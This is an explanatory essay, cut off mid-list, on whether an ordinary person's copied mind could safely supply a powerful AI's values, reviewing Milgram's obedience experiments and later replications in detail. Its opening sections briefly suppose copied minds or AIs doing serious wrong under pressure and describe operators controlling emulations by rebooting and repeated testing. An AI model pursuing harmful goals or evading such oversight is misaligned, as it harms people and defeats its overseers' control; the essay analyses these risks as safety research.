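# Situational pressure, the moral failures of ordinary people, and what they mean for using one person's mind as the source of an AI's values

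## What does it mean to use an ordinary person's mind as the source of an AI's values?

Situational pressure is any feature of a person's circumstances, such as an order, a group, a role or a shortage of time, that makes a kind of conduct more likely in most people. Psychologists began to study it experimentally in earnest after the Second World War, when many wanted to know how so many unremarkable people had taken part in mass murder. The best-known work is Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment from the early 1960s. In its most famous version, about two thirds of the participants went on to the last switch of a machine that the experimenter said gave another man electric shocks. Other researchers followed with mock prisons and staged emergencies, and historians asked similar questions about killers in uniform. The lesson in textbooks was that decent people will do serious wrong if circumstances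 push them hard enough. Some of the findings have held up since then, but others have proved weaker than first reported or been discredited.

Nobody knows how to write down human values in a form that a powerful machine could safely pursue. A person already has such values, so one proposal in AI safety theory is to copy a person. The value template is the person whose copied mind or learned judgement supplies the AI's goals. If ordinary people do serious wrong under common pressures, the copy might too, and with far more power.

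### Why copy a person at all?

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) calls the underlying difficulty "value specification", the problem of getting an artificial general intelligence, a system that equals or exceeds human intelligence in a wide variety of cognitive tasks, to work towards the right goals. John Danaher's *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (2014), a blog commentary on a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, shows how the obvious approach of writing the goals down as rules fails. His example is Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not harm a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. People come to harm all the time, so a powerful machine that followed the law literally might put everyone into an artificial coma. Redefining "harm" to exclude comas doesn't solve the problem, because the new definition will have its own gaps. Danaher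 adds that every known moral rule has counterexamples. For example, a rule to bring about the most good seems to permit killing one person to give organs to five others, and people recoil from that because of intuitions they share and have never had to write down.

*Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) describes a similar case, in which an AI with the goal of pleasing its sponsor turns him into a grinning idiot. Greater intelligence would not help, because it would only make the AI better at reaching a bad goal. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) defends the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal.

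A human being, on the other hand, already has whatever makes the coma look absurd. One way to get at it is to train a system on the person's judgements, as shown by what she says or chooses. The other is whole brain emulation, a computer program that reproduces a particular brain closely enough to think and act as that person would.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) defines a simulation as a model that matches the outputs of the original, and an emulation as one that also reproduces the internal causes of those outputs at a chosen level of biological detail. Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model can imitate her style and repeat her opinions, but a diary holds far less information than her brain. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model will probably make something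 up, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there is none. The two would differ in the same way on moral questions she never wrote about.

Bostrom argues that if engineers create a digital intelligence directly from a human template, as they would with an emulation, "the digital intelligence might inherit the motivations of the human template", and it might keep some of them even after being enhanced to superintelligence. He warns that the values could easily become corrupted during uploading, or later during operation and enhancement.

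Bostrom offers inheritance from a human mind as one of three grounds for predicting what a superintelligent agent would want, along with the competence of its designers and the subgoals that almost any agent would find useful. But a faithful copy of a cruel man would be just as predictable as a copy of a kind one. Anna Salamon makes much the same case as Bostrom in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman. She says emulations are attractive because they are "a relatively known quantity compared to AIs" and have our values. She then concedes that this has its downsides, while showing a picture of marching soldiers.

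People who work on brain emulation have taken the idea seriously. *Building Brains on a Computer*, an Asimov Press essay by a contributor to a report on the field, says that its author took up the subject mainly out of concern about AI, hoping that thought and behaviour taken directly from human brains would make AI models act more in line with human values. The author is now less sure of this, given how fast AI is developing. Emulation also has a long way to go. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the largest piece of human brain yet mapped down to single synapses, the contacts between nerve cells, measures about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole.

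A further difficulty is that inheriting human values might take a more faithful emulation than doing a job would, a point recorded in *Superintelligence 27*, Katja Grace's notes on Bostrom's book. Research on fruit flies suggests how this could happen. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) describes a model by Philip Shiu and colleagues that takes from the fly's wiring map which neurons connect to which, and how often. Every neuron in the model has the same electrical settings, and a single number, fitted by trial and error, scales the strength of every connection, yet the model produces some simple behaviours. But wiring varies little between flies, and Mineault notes that learning drives much more of the function in mammalian cortex. A human copy built this way could therefore perhaps do useful work while missing much of what made the person who she was. The rest of the argument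 assumes a good copy, since that is the case most favourable to the proposal.

### What a person values, does, and would do elsewhere

Most discussions of templates start by asking whom to choose. Danaher remarks that it might be wonderful to raise a Florence Nightingale to superintelligence and a nightmare to do the same with a Hitler. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli et al., 2024) takes Gandhi as its exemplary mind and finds that even he would raise hard questions about identity and values. Research on situational pressure raises a different problem. A person who is decent by every sign anyone could have checked might still do something terrible in circumstances she has never been in.

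A bookkeeper may believe that fraud is wrong and have kept honest books for twenty years, yet still be someone who would backdate an invoice if a new director pressured her in the right way. Her belief concerns her values, meaning what she cares about and would stand by on reflection, while the twenty years of honest books are her conduct. What she would do in a situation that has not come up depends both on the situation and on her dispositions, which are her lasting tendencies to act, feel or judge in certain ways. Someone could know everything about her belief and her past conduct and still be wrong about what she would do under that pressure.

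The research measures some of these better than others. An experiment like Milgram's records what people do, usually in one situation and on one occasion. A questionnaire records what people say they value, or how they think they would act. Researchers can only infer what a person would do in other situations, and much of the dispute over the evidence is about how far that inference can go.

The two kinds of template also transfer different traits. An emulation of the bookkeeper has both her horror of fraud and her readiness to give in to a director. A system trained on her considered opinions would take on the horror, if the training went well, but need not take on the weakness. If it were trained on records of her daily work instead, it might pick up both. Even an exact copy would not have to repeat the original's life. Mineault and colleagues point out that a replica may behave in unintended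 ways when it meets different inputs, and that identical twins can lead very different lives.

### The argument against an ordinary template

Put as a series of numbered steps, the worry runs like this:

1. A large share of ordinary people do serious wrong under pressures that are common in human life, such as orders, groups, roles and haste.
2. A copied person who supplied the goals of a powerful AI would face pressures at least as strong.
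3. A mind that would do serious wrong under the pressures it is going to face is not a safe source of goals for a powerful AI.
4. So an ordinary person is not a safe value template.

The argument needs premise 3, but people who find the worry convincing tend to go straight from premises 1 and 2 to the conclusion. Premise 3 is where the difference between values and conduct matters. If the bookkeeper gives in to the director and hates herself for it, her values may be fine. Writers on AI disagree about whether those values could then serve as the source of an AI's goals.

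Almost all of the psychological evidence bears on premise 1, including the experiments on obedience, on mock prisons, on helping strangers and on whether a good deed loosens people's scruples, as well as the historical work on perpetrators of mass killing. The word "large" in the premise matters because if two people in three would fail, a template picked at random will probably be a bad one, while if only one in fifty would, careful screening might be enough, provided it can find that one. "Serious" matters because walking past a stranger who needs help is much less grave than killing someone, and a finding about the first does not by itself establish the second. Premise 1 also depends on how much bad conduct comes from the situation and how much from the person. If stable differences between people have a large effect, some people may not give in to the usual pressures.

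No experiment tests premise 2, because there are no copied people to test, so we can only reason about what operators could do to one. Salamon gives several examples in her talk. An operator could save a copy at a moment of peak productivity and reboot it whenever it began to feel differently, and she jokes that Big Brother could use this to hold someone's goals in place. Operators could also place copies in "very careful roles" and test them repeatedly from the same starting point. She compares the result to a panopticon, a prison where inmates can always be watched. No human employer has ever had that sort of control over anyone. But some of these tools would count against the premise. Operators could use repeated testing from a saved state to find out how a person acts under pressure before giving that person any power. Running copies faster might also remove time pressure. Salamon calculates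 that a project with a four-year lead whose emulations ran a thousand times faster than people would have four thousand years of thinking time.

Experiments can only partly inform premise 3. They can show whether people who did wrong under pressure still thought it was wrong or had come to believe in what they were doing, but how much that should matter for a template is a moral and engineering question.

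### Terms for reading the evidence

A made-up study can illustrate the technical terms. In it, a cashier deliberately gives customers $10 too much change, and researchers record how much of the extra money each customer keeps.

If most customers keep the money when there is a queue behind them but hand it back when the shop is empty, the situation is affecting their behaviour. If the same few customers keep it whether or not there is a queue, the difference lies in their dispositions. Real data nearly always show both effects, so it is useful to ask how large each one is.

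An effect size answers this for a difference between groups. The usual measure, $d$, is the difference between two averages divided by the spread (the standard deviation) within the groups:

$$d = \frac{M_1 - M_2}{SD}$$

If hurried customers keep $6 on average, unhurried ones keep $5, and the standard deviation in each group is $2, then $d = 0.5$. If the data are bell-shaped, about 69% of the hurried customers keep more than the average unhurried one, so the groups overlap heavily. Psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The related measure $g$ corrects for small samples.

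A correlation, $r$, measures how closely two quantities go together, on a scale from -1 to 1. Suppose that customers' scores on an honesty questionnaire correlate at 0.3 with the money they hand back. Then, again for bell-shaped data, about 60% of the customers who score above average also return more than average, where chance alone would give 50%. That is of some use for predicting averages over many people or many occasions, and of little use for betting on what one customer will do today. The two measures convert into each other. For two groups of equal size,

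$$r = \frac{d}{\sqrt{d^2 + 4}}$$

so the hurry effect of $d = 0.5$ comes to a correlation of about 0.24. The conversion matters because studies of situations tend to report $d$ and studies of personality tend to report $r$. A reader who compares the raw numbers will think that situations are about twice as powerful as they are.

Publication bias occurs when positive results are published more often than null results. Suppose hurry has no effect and a hundred teams test it, each with a 5% risk of a false positive. About five will find an effect by chance, and if journals publish only those five, every published study will report an effect. Preregistration is a partial remedy, in which researchers file their hypothesis, sample size and analysis before they collect any data. A team that has registered a plan to count the money kept by 400 customers cannot switch to counting how many smiled at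 the cashier if it finds no effect on the money.

Demand characteristics are cues that lead participants to guess what the experimenter hopes to see. A customer who spots someone with a clipboard beside the till may hand the money back because she guesses that her honesty is being tested. The study would then make people look more honest than they are. Participants may also act cruelly because they guess that the experimenter hopes they will, which would make people look crueler than they are.

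## How many people obeyed in Milgram's experiments, and under which conditions?

Stanley Milgram, an assistant professor at Yale, ran 23 versions of his obedience experiment between August 1961 and May 1962. The obedience rate, meaning the share of participants who gave every shock the procedure called for, was above 90% in one version and only one in 40 in another. The famous figure of two thirds describes a few of these versions, so what we can conclude from it about ordinary people depends on how those versions were set up.

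### One session, step by step

Milgram (1963) described the first version of the experiment in *Behavioral Study of Obedience*. He used a newspaper advertisement and letters to recruit 40 men aged 20 to 50 from New Haven and nearby towns for what he called a study of memory and learning. They included postal clerks, high school teachers, salesmen, engineers and labourers. Each man received $4.50 for turning up and could keep it whatever happened afterwards.

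At the laboratory the participant met two people, both working for Milgram. A rather stern man in a grey technician's coat played the experimenter, and a mild-mannered accountant of 47 posed as a second volunteer. The experimenter said that scientists knew very little about how punishment affects learning, and had the two volunteers draw slips of paper to decide who would be the teacher and who the learner. Both slips said "Teacher", so the accountant always became the learner. He sat strapped to a chair in an adjoining room, with an electrode on his wrist that was supposedly connected to a shock generator. When he asked about the shocks, the experimenter replied that they could be extremely painful but caused no permanent tissue damage.

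The generator had a row of 30 switches, from 15 to 450 volts in steps of 15. Labels above them went from "Slight Shock" up to "Danger: Severe Shock", and the last two switches were marked only "XXX". The learner never received a shock, but the participant got a real one of 45 volts on his wrist before he began. He then read out pairs of words and tested the learner's memory of them. After each wrong answer he had to announce the voltage and press the switch, moving up one switch every time. By design, the learner gave about three wrong answers for every right one.

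In this first version, the learner did not protest until the twentieth switch, at 300 volts, when he pounded on the wall and stopped answering. He pounded again at 315 volts, and the participant heard nothing from him after that. The experimenter told participants to treat silence as a wrong answer and continue.

If a participant balked, the experimenter had four prods to use in order. He first said "Please continue", then that the experiment required the participant to continue, then that it was "absolutely essential" to continue, and finally that the participant had no other choice. The session ended when the participant refused after the fourth prod or had pressed the 450-volt switch. The prods started again from the first each time a participant balked, so someone could object repeatedly and still count as fully obedient. The experimenter often applied more pressure than this script suggests,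 and *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) points to tape recordings in which he goes well beyond the four prods.

Of the 40 men, 26 continued to the final shock. Nobody stopped before 300 volts. Five men stopped at 300, four more after the 315-volt shock, and the remaining five between 330 and 375. Many of those who went on sweated, trembled or stuttered, and Milgram had to halt one session when a salesman's nervous laughter became a violent seizure.

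### Which version gives 65%, and which 62.5%?

In the version just described, which Milgram's notes list as condition 1, 65% of participants obeyed (26 of 40). In condition 2, where the learner cries out from the next room and demands at 150 volts to be let go, 62.5% obeyed (25 of 40). Both figures are cited as the result of "the" Milgram experiment.

Exactly 26 of 40 participants also obeyed in two later versions, which has added to the confusion. These were condition 5, in which the learner mentions heart trouble at the start and complains about it later, and condition 20, in which all the participants were women. *The prescriptive power of the television host* (Beauvois, Courbet and Oberlé, 2012) gives 62.5% as the rate in the 1963 article, and *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025) gives it for the heart-trouble version.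 The rate was 65% in both cases. The condition numbers here follow Milgram's notes, which use a different numbering from his 1974 book.

The two rates differ by only one person, too little to affect the substance. With a sample of 40, the margin of error is roughly 15 percentage points, so the data are consistent with a true rate anywhere from just under half to about three quarters.

### Changing one thing at a time

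Most of the other versions changed one feature of the basic procedure. The counts below come from Haslam and colleagues, who checked them against Milgram's handwritten data sheets.

| What happened in this version | Condition | Went to 450 volts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person pressed the switch while the participant read out the words | 13 | 37 of 40 | 92.5% |
| Two supposed fellow teachers urged the participant to obey | 9 | 29 of 40 | 72.5% |
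| The learner made no protest until he pounded on the wall at 300 volts | 1 | 26 of 40 | 65% |
| The learner cried out from the next room | 2 | 25 of 40 | 62.5% |
| The learner sat in the same room | 3 | 16 of 40 | 40% |
| The participant held the learner's hand to a shock plate | 4 | 12 of 40 | 30% |
| The experimenter left the room | 18 | 9 of 40 | 22.5% |
| Two experimenters disagreed about whether to go on | 15 | 4 of 20 | 20% |
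| The learner was a friend or relative | 24 | 3 of 20 | 15% |
| Two supposed fellow teachers refused to go on | 7 | 4 of 40 | 10% |
| The participant chose the shock level himself | 14 | 1 of 40 | 2.5% |

The bottom row matters most for understanding what these people valued. When nobody told them to raise the voltage, 39 out of 40 never reached the highest voltage, so a wish to hurt the learner can't explain what happened in the other versions. Another condition also supports this: the experimenter told the participant to stop while the learner urged him to continue, and all 20 participants stopped.

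A small change also raised the obedience rate. In the condition in the top row, the participant only read out the words while someone else gave the shocks, and all but three people stayed to the end. Haslam and colleagues found that none of the ten social psychology textbooks they examined mentioned this condition.

Comparing two rows at a time is risky, though, because the groups are so small. When Milgram ran the version with heart trouble at Yale, 26 of 40 people obeyed, but when he ran it there with different actors, only 20 did. In a matching version in a dingy office in the industrial town of Bridgeport, 19 of 40 obeyed. Textbooks often cite the Bridgeport result as proof that Yale's prestige had raised the rate, but it was only one person below the lower of the two Yale results.

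To get round this, Haslam and colleagues pooled the conditions and analysed them as one large study. They left out two in which going to 450 volts would have meant disobeying the experimenter. That left 21 conditions and 740 people, of whom 323 (43.6%) went to the end. They then coded every condition on 14 features and used logistic regression, a method that estimates how much each feature matters while the others stay fixed:

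$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = B_0 + B_1x_1 + B_2x_2 + \dots$$

Here $p$ is the probability that a participant goes to 450 volts, and $p/(1-p)$ is the odds of full obedience. In condition 2, 25 people obeyed and 15 did not, so the odds were about 1.7. Each $x$ is a feature of the condition, usually 1 if present and 0 if absent, and each $B$ is the weight of that feature. A feature with weight $B$ multiplies the odds by $e^B$. The largest weight in absolute value, −2.79, is for conditions in which the experimenter gave no explicit order to raise the shocks, and it means the odds were about 16 times lower in those conditions.

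Eight of the 14 features made a reliable difference. Obedience was lower when:

- the experimenter gave no explicit order to raise the shocks;
- fellow teachers refused to go on;
- the learner was physically closer;
- the experimenter was out of the room;
- the learner was a friend or relative;
- two experimenters contradicted each other.

Obedience was higher when somebody else pressed the switch. The eighth result is odd because, with the other features held fixed, people obeyed more when the person in charge was a supposed fellow participant instead of a researcher. Haslam and colleagues suspect that this comes from overlap between the features, and only 40 people took part in the two relevant conditions. The participants' sex, the learner's heart trouble and the move to Bridgeport made no reliable difference. The effect of pressure from fellow teachers to go on narrowly missed statistical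 significance.

Several of the features in the analysis, including the friend or relative and the refusing peers, each occur in only one condition, so neither the model nor further calculation can separate their effects from those of anything else peculiar to that condition.

The 43.6% figure is an average over the conditions Milgram chose to test, not the share of people who will hurt a stranger on command. The average would have been lower if he had run more conditions with the experimenter out of the room. Milgram's figures support premise 1 of the argument against an ordinary template when people have an authority beside them and a victim behind a wall, but not when similar people are left to choose for themselves.

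### What people expected

Milgram gave 14 psychology majors at Yale a detailed description of the experiment and asked how 100 Americans of various occupations would behave. Their estimates of how many would go to 450 volts ranged from none to three, averaging 1.2. Psychiatrists who read the protocol gave an even lower estimate. According to Haslam and colleagues, the actual rate of 62.5% was 500 times the psychiatrists' estimate, which puts it at about one person in 800.

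Milgram conceded that a written description may not convey what the situation was like. That can't be the whole explanation, because people who watched sessions through one-way mirrors also underestimated how far participants would go. Elms (2009) recalls in *Obedience Lite* that he saw about 100 participants during his first summer as Milgram's research assistant. He and Milgram competed to predict who would obey, and they learned to spot some tipping points but never became fully accurate.

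The psychiatrists' guess was much closer to what people did when they could choose the shock level themselves. Perhaps they pictured what a decent person would want to do and gave too little weight to the experimenter. Their error is discouraging for anyone who hopes to find a reliable template for an AI's values by asking experts how a candidate would behave in an unfamiliar situation. Screening also requires predictions about individuals, and Elms and Milgram still got some of those wrong after watching dozens of people in the same room.

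### Burger's replication and the 150-volt stop

Ethics rules adopted after Milgram's work made it nearly impossible to repeat the full procedure at an American university, so Burger ran a shortened version in 2006, reported in *Replicating Milgram* (2009). He tested 70 adults using the heart-trouble version but stopped everyone at 150 volts, when the learner first protests in words. He also screened out people who might react badly, cut the sample shock to 15 volts, and told participants several times that they could leave and keep their money.

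Burger chose 150 volts because it had been a turning point in Milgram's data. In the original version, 33 of the 40 participants (82.5%) went past it, and 26 of those 33 (79%) continued to the end. In Burger's replication, 70% were willing to continue past 150 volts, which was not statistically significantly different from 82.5%. If 79% of those willing participants would also have continued to the end, the obedience rate would have been about 55%.

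That last step is an extrapolation, and Elms objects to relying on it so heavily. Milgram's results were striking because people continued while the learner screamed and after he fell silent. Most of this happened after 150 volts, as did much of the visible distress. Elms also cites Dominic Packer's re-analysis of eight of Milgram's conditions, which found that more people refused at 150 volts than at any other level, but that 63% of those who refused did so at another point. In Milgram's first version, nobody stopped before 300 volts, so ending the experiment at 150 volts would have given an obedience rate of 100% instead of 65%.

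Elms thinks the screening may have pushed Burger's rate up as well. Burger excluded anyone who had heard of Milgram's experiments, and those people might have been the most likely to refuse. He also turned away volunteers who seemed likely to find the session upsetting. The weak sample shock may have led the rest to think the generator wasn't very dangerous. These suspicions are reasonable, but Elms has no data on the size of any of these effects.

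A short procedure can still show whether people refuse when the learner first asks to be let out. Elms accepts that it can also be used to compare groups that go through it under different circumstances. But it can't establish how many people would go on to 450 volts, and the extrapolation becomes less reliable the more a new study differs from the version that produced the 79% figure.

Burger made one such comparison by having some participants first watch another supposed teacher refuse to go on. They obeyed as often as participants who had seen nobody refuse. In Milgram's version with two refusing peers, only four out of 40 went to the end. Burger used only one refuser, and he could not have detected any influence that took hold after 150 volts. Still, his result is a reason for caution about assuming that one dissenter is enough to free everyone else.

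### Replications in Poland

Dariusz Dolinski, Tomasz Grzyb and colleagues published a Polish replication in 2017. According to a summary by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, they tested 40 men and 40 women aged 18 to 69, using ten buttons instead of 30. Ninety per cent pressed the last one. Refusals were three times as common when the learner was a woman, but only about eight people refused. Uzelac and Yang point out in *Obedience to Authority* that this is a ceiling effect, meaning that when nearly everyone obeys, it is hard to detect anything that changes the rate.

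Burger's 70% is the share of people who would carry on after hearing the protest at 150 volts, whereas the Polish 90% is the share who pressed the tenth button. The difference between the two figures therefore doesn't show that Poles were more obedient than Americans.

Grzyb and Dolinski's later experiment had the same ceiling effect. Milgram's "teacher" tests the learner without teaching him, and they suspected that someone who had taught him would feel more responsible for his mistakes and so be less willing to punish them. Half of their 80 participants spent about eight minutes helping the learner memorise pairs of syllables, while the other half met him but left him to study alone. Everyone then faced ten switches. The researchers left out the learner's final demand to be released, which made the tenth switch easier to press than in Burger's study.

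Of the 40 examiners, 36 pressed all ten, compared with 31 of the 40 people who had taught. The difference was in the predicted direction but was not statistically significant ($p = 0.13$). The odds of refusing were 2.6 times as high for the teachers (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 9.32), so the data are compatible with a large effect and also with a small one in the opposite direction. A Bayesian analysis of the same outcome favoured no difference by about seven to one. However, the experimenter had to prod the teachers significantly more often ($p = 0.025$), which suggests that teaching made people more hesitant. The paper's title claims that teaching can reduce obedience, which is more than the main result supports.

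Another Polish study, *Doubting the power of prestige* (Grzyb and colleagues, 2025), followed up on Milgram's move to Bridgeport by varying where the experiment took place and how the experimenter justified it. Neither change made a significant difference, and obedience stayed close to Milgram's levels, according to the study's entry in FORRT's *Replicating Milgram*, part of an online atlas of replications. Grzyb and Dolinski also cite recent work in which people obeyed just as readily when the experimenter presented the memory task as a commercial marketing test. These findings agree with the pooled analysis of Milgram's data, where the setting had no reliable effect. The university's prestige, which Milgram listed first among the features that might explain his results, may have had little effect on them.

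### A game show that went to the end

Beauvois and colleagues chose not to stop the experiment at 150 volts. In their view, such a limit does little to make it more ethical, because being willing to harm someone is immoral however much harm is done. They moved the procedure into a French television studio with a live audience of about 100, and told participants that they were helping to test the pilot of a game show. Participants could not win a prize, but each received 40 euros. The participant asked a contestant 27 questions, 24 of which he was scripted to get wrong, and punished each mistake with a supposed shock, rising from 20 to 460 volts. The host had prods much like Milgram's, plus a fifth in which she called on the audience to join in.

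Seventy-six people took part in a French television version of Milgram's experiment, after the researchers dropped four who already knew of his work. Global Voices' *France* (2010) reports that 81% gave the 460-volt shock. That is higher than Milgram's 62.5%, but the groups were small and a television studio differs from a laboratory in many ways, so the comparison is weak evidence that people have become more obedient. The result does show that high obedience across the full range of voltages was not limited to Americans in the early 1960s, or to obedience to scientists in laboratory coats.

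For 19 of the participants, a supposed production assistant ran onto the stage at 120 volts and said the game was too immoral to continue. The host brushed her aside, and her protest did not reduce obedience the way the researchers had expected. Like Burger's single refuser, she had far less effect than Milgram's two refusing peers. However, she was a member of the crew, while Milgram's refusers had appeared to be fellow volunteers.

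The host's presence seems to have mattered more. In a condition the researchers added late in the study, she walked off at 80 volts and left the players to continue without her. The Independent's *The electrifying power of game show hosts* reports that only 28% did so, close to the 22.5% Milgram found when his experimenter left the room. But the game show condition had just seven participants, so the 28% was two people.

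## Why did Milgram's participants go on, and did they believe the shocks were real?

Milgram's obedience rate counts everyone who pressed the last switch, whether or not they believed the shocks were real. Anyone who pressed it convinced that the experiment was staged did nothing very wrong. So the more participants saw through the deception, the less Milgram's figures support the claim that ordinary people do serious wrong under pressure.

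### Did participants think they were hurting anyone?

Martin Orne and Charles Holland argued in 1968 that participants must have sensed that a university would not let a volunteer come to serious harm, and so assumed it was safe to continue. Milgram answered that 80.1% of his participants later said they had believed the shocks were "fully" or "probably" real. Russell (2024), in *Stanley Milgram’s Obedience Studies*, reviews the dispute and quotes an obedient participant who figured, much as Orne and Holland supposed, that the researchers wouldn't make trouble for themselves by injuring someone.

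Milgram's files held a more detailed analysis that he never published, in which his assistant Taketo Murata compared how firmly participants believed in the shocks with how far they went. *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (Perry, Brannigan and colleagues, 2019) reports that in 18 of the 23 conditions, people who fully believed they were causing pain gave lower shocks on average than people who did not. If belief made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 5 would occur by chance only about one time in a hundred. Because the comparison is within each condition, the pattern also can't be explained by believers being concentrated in the versions where most people stopped early.

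The analysis draws on 656 questionnaires that participants completed after the experiment. Gina Perry told Dolan (2019), in *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments cast doubt on his claims*, that people who believed the learner was in pain were two and a half times more likely to defy the experimenter. She concludes that empathy and altruism were the dominant reactions, and stresses that a majority, 56%, refused at some point. But the 56% are just the participants left after subtracting the 43.6% who obeyed, and that obedience rate reflects the mix of conditions Milgram chose.

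Perry's result is compatible with Milgram's 80.1%, because his figure includes people who thought the shocks were probably real and her group of full believers does not. A bigger difficulty is that participants reported their beliefs after they had acted. People who had gone to 450 volts had good reason to remember having doubts, and people who had refused had good reason to remember being sure the shocks were real. Some of the correlation may therefore exist because conduct affected reported belief, and we can't tell from questionnaires how much.

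Interviews recorded straight after the sessions left participants less time for this kind of revision. Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz listened to 91 of them, 46 with obedient participants and 45 with defiant ones. *New analysis suggests most Milgram participants realised the "obedience experiments" were not really dangerous* (Jarrett, 2017) reports that 72% of the obedient participants claimed at least once that the learner hadn't really been harmed. They didn't necessarily think the shocks were fake. One man said the experimenter would have stopped him if it had been that serious. He could have thought the shocks were real and painful, and trusted the experimenter to keep them within bounds.

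Defenders of the experiment argue that participants sweated, trembled and stuttered, which seems unlikely if they thought the shocks were fake. Caspar (2021), in *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority*, notes that this is weak evidence of belief, because a virtual-reality version of the experiment produced physiological signs of stress in people who could see that the set-up was fake. Still, a measurable stress response is much less severe than the seizure that made Milgram halt one session.

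Russell also defends the experiment with an argument he developed with Gregory. Because of the wall, no participant could know for certain that the shocks were fake. A participant with doubts could protect the learner by stopping, and some did. One man, whose friend was the learner, told the experimenter he didn't believe the shocks were real. When the experimenter asked why he didn't carry on, he said he couldn't take that chance. On this view, it hardly matters how many people were fooled, because everyone who went to 450 volts was willing to risk another person's safety.

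The argument supports a weaker finding than Milgram claimed. How wrong it was to go on depends on how sure the participant was that the shocks were fake. Going on was nearly as bad as knowingly torturing someone if he thought there was an even chance that the shocks were real, but careless if he was 99% sure that they weren't. Answers such as "probably" don't distinguish these cases, so Russell goes too far in claiming that the argument, if valid, nullifies Orne and Holland's criticism.

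Emilie Caspar, a neuroscientist, avoids the problem by using real shocks. Her volunteers come in pairs and take turns as "agent" and "victim". Each sees the other sign the consent form, and the agent watches the victim's hand twitch on a screen at every shock. Caspar reports that of about 800 people she had tested in earlier studies of coercive orders, only 27 disobeyed her, 21 of them to spare the victim. People will obey orders to cause pain even when they know the pain is real. But these shocks were only mildly painful, at a level set for each person, and the victim had agreed to them. Few people would call giving them a serious wrong, so her figure can't simply replace Milgram's.

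### What an explanation has to fit

Many of Milgram's participants probably thought that they were hurting the learner, or that they might be. Researchers have offered several explanations of why these participants went on, and four of them make different predictions about the experimenter's prods, who felt responsible, and the strain that participants showed.

| Explanation | Prods | Responsibility | Strain |
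|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic state: participants saw themselves as instruments of the experimenter | A direct order should work best | Obedient participants should put it on the experimenter | Low, once they have handed over responsibility |
| Engaged followership: participants believed in the research | Appeals to the experiment should work, and bare orders should not | Obedient participants should accept their own part | Low, unless they also identify with the learner |
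| Small steps: each shock was only slightly stronger than the last | A mild prompt should be enough for one more switch | Participants should feel responsible and look for excuses | Rising with the voltage |
| Fear of a confrontation: refusing meant being rude to the experimenter's face | Polite prods should be hard to resist, and a rude one easier | Participants should blame themselves | High, since both choices are unpleasant |

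The mild prods generally worked. Grzyb and Dolinski report that the last prod, "You have no other choice, you must go on", which is the only direct order, always led to refusal. This is weaker evidence about direct orders than it seems, because only people who had already balked at the three milder prods heard it. The experimenter also departed from the script, which makes the effect of the prods harder to judge. Russell describes archival research by Stephen Gibson, who found five extra prods that Milgram never published, and by Perry, who found that the experimenter told one woman to continue 26 times.

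Participants also assigned shares of responsibility for the learner's suffering, adding up to 100%, to themselves, the experimenter and the learner. Grzyb and Dolinski report that those who had disobeyed saw themselves as mainly responsible, while the fully obedient assigned only slightly more responsibility to the experimenter than to themselves.

### Did participants hand over their responsibility?

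Milgram's explanation was the agentic state, in which a person sees himself as carrying out someone else's will and so not responsible for what he does. Taken at face value, this explanation fits the evidence poorly. The direct order failed to make participants continue, obedient participants held themselves nearly as responsible as the experimenter, and, as Uzelac and Yang point out, participants were far from emotionally detached.

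Grzyb and Dolinski nevertheless defend it. They argue that a subordinate can hear an authority's polite request as a command, so it is unsurprising that "Please continue" worked. They think the last prod failed because it contradicted a promise that participants could withdraw at any time. That explanation fits modern replications, where researchers repeat such a promise several times, better than Milgram's sessions, where the assurance was that participants could keep their money whatever happened. They also note that participants answered questions about responsibility only after the session, when self-blame is likely, and may have felt differently while pressing the switches.

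They may be right about that, but if a person in an agentic state can tremble, argue and accept close to half the blame, it is hard to say what observation would count against the theory. Lawfare's *The Psychology of a New Obedience Paradigm* adds that Milgram had no independent evidence that participants felt responsibility shift to the experimenter, and that the theory can't explain why some people refused in the same situation.

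Caspar's laboratory work supplies some of the missing evidence. She measures felt agency, the sense of controlling one's actions and their results, by having people judge the time between an action and its effect, which seems shorter when they feel in control. In her experiments, the gap seems longer when people give shocks under orders than when they choose freely. Under orders, they also report less responsibility and guilt, and respond with less empathy to the victim's pain. The time judgements are harder to dismiss as excuses because participants aren't being asked about blame.

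This supports Milgram's idea that orders change how an act feels to the person who carries it out, but it doesn't show that the change causes obedience. Le and Caspar mention in *The Effect of Experimenter Identification on (Dis)Obedience and Its Mechanisms* that the same loss of agency appears, more weakly, when people follow instructions in harmless tasks. So following instructions may weaken people's sense of control in general, whether or not they also give up moral responsibility.

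### Did they believe in the research?

Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam propose engaged followership, the theory that people harm others under authority because they identify with its cause, which for Milgram's participants was science. The theory accounts well for the prods, since "The experiment requires that you continue" appeals to the research while "You have no other choice" does not. It also fits a survey Milgram posted to participants afterward, in which many said they were glad to have taken part in important work. By then, though, they had learned what the study was really about, and it was comforting to think they had helped science.

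The interviews held immediately after the experiment are evidence against the idea that participants went on out of devotion to science. Jarrett reports that fewer than a quarter of the obedient participants mentioned the importance of the experiment, even though Hollander and Turowetz interpreted that category as broadly as they could. Only six of the 91 interviewees used the word "science" or "scientific". Just under 60% of the obedient participants said they had been following instructions, and about 10% said they had taken the money and were honouring a contract. Many gave more than one reason. People don't always name their motives, but if devotion to science had kept these participants going, more of them would probably have mentioned it.

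Grzyb and Dolinski have several more objections, of uneven strength:

- Reicher and Haslam asked people to read descriptions of Milgram's versions and judge whether participants would identify more with the experimenter or with the learner. Across versions, identification with the experimenter went with obedience. In the heart-trouble version, however, the expert judges thought identification with the learner was stronger, and obedience there was among the highest. This is an awkward case for the theory, but a single exception doesn't cancel a correlation across many versions.
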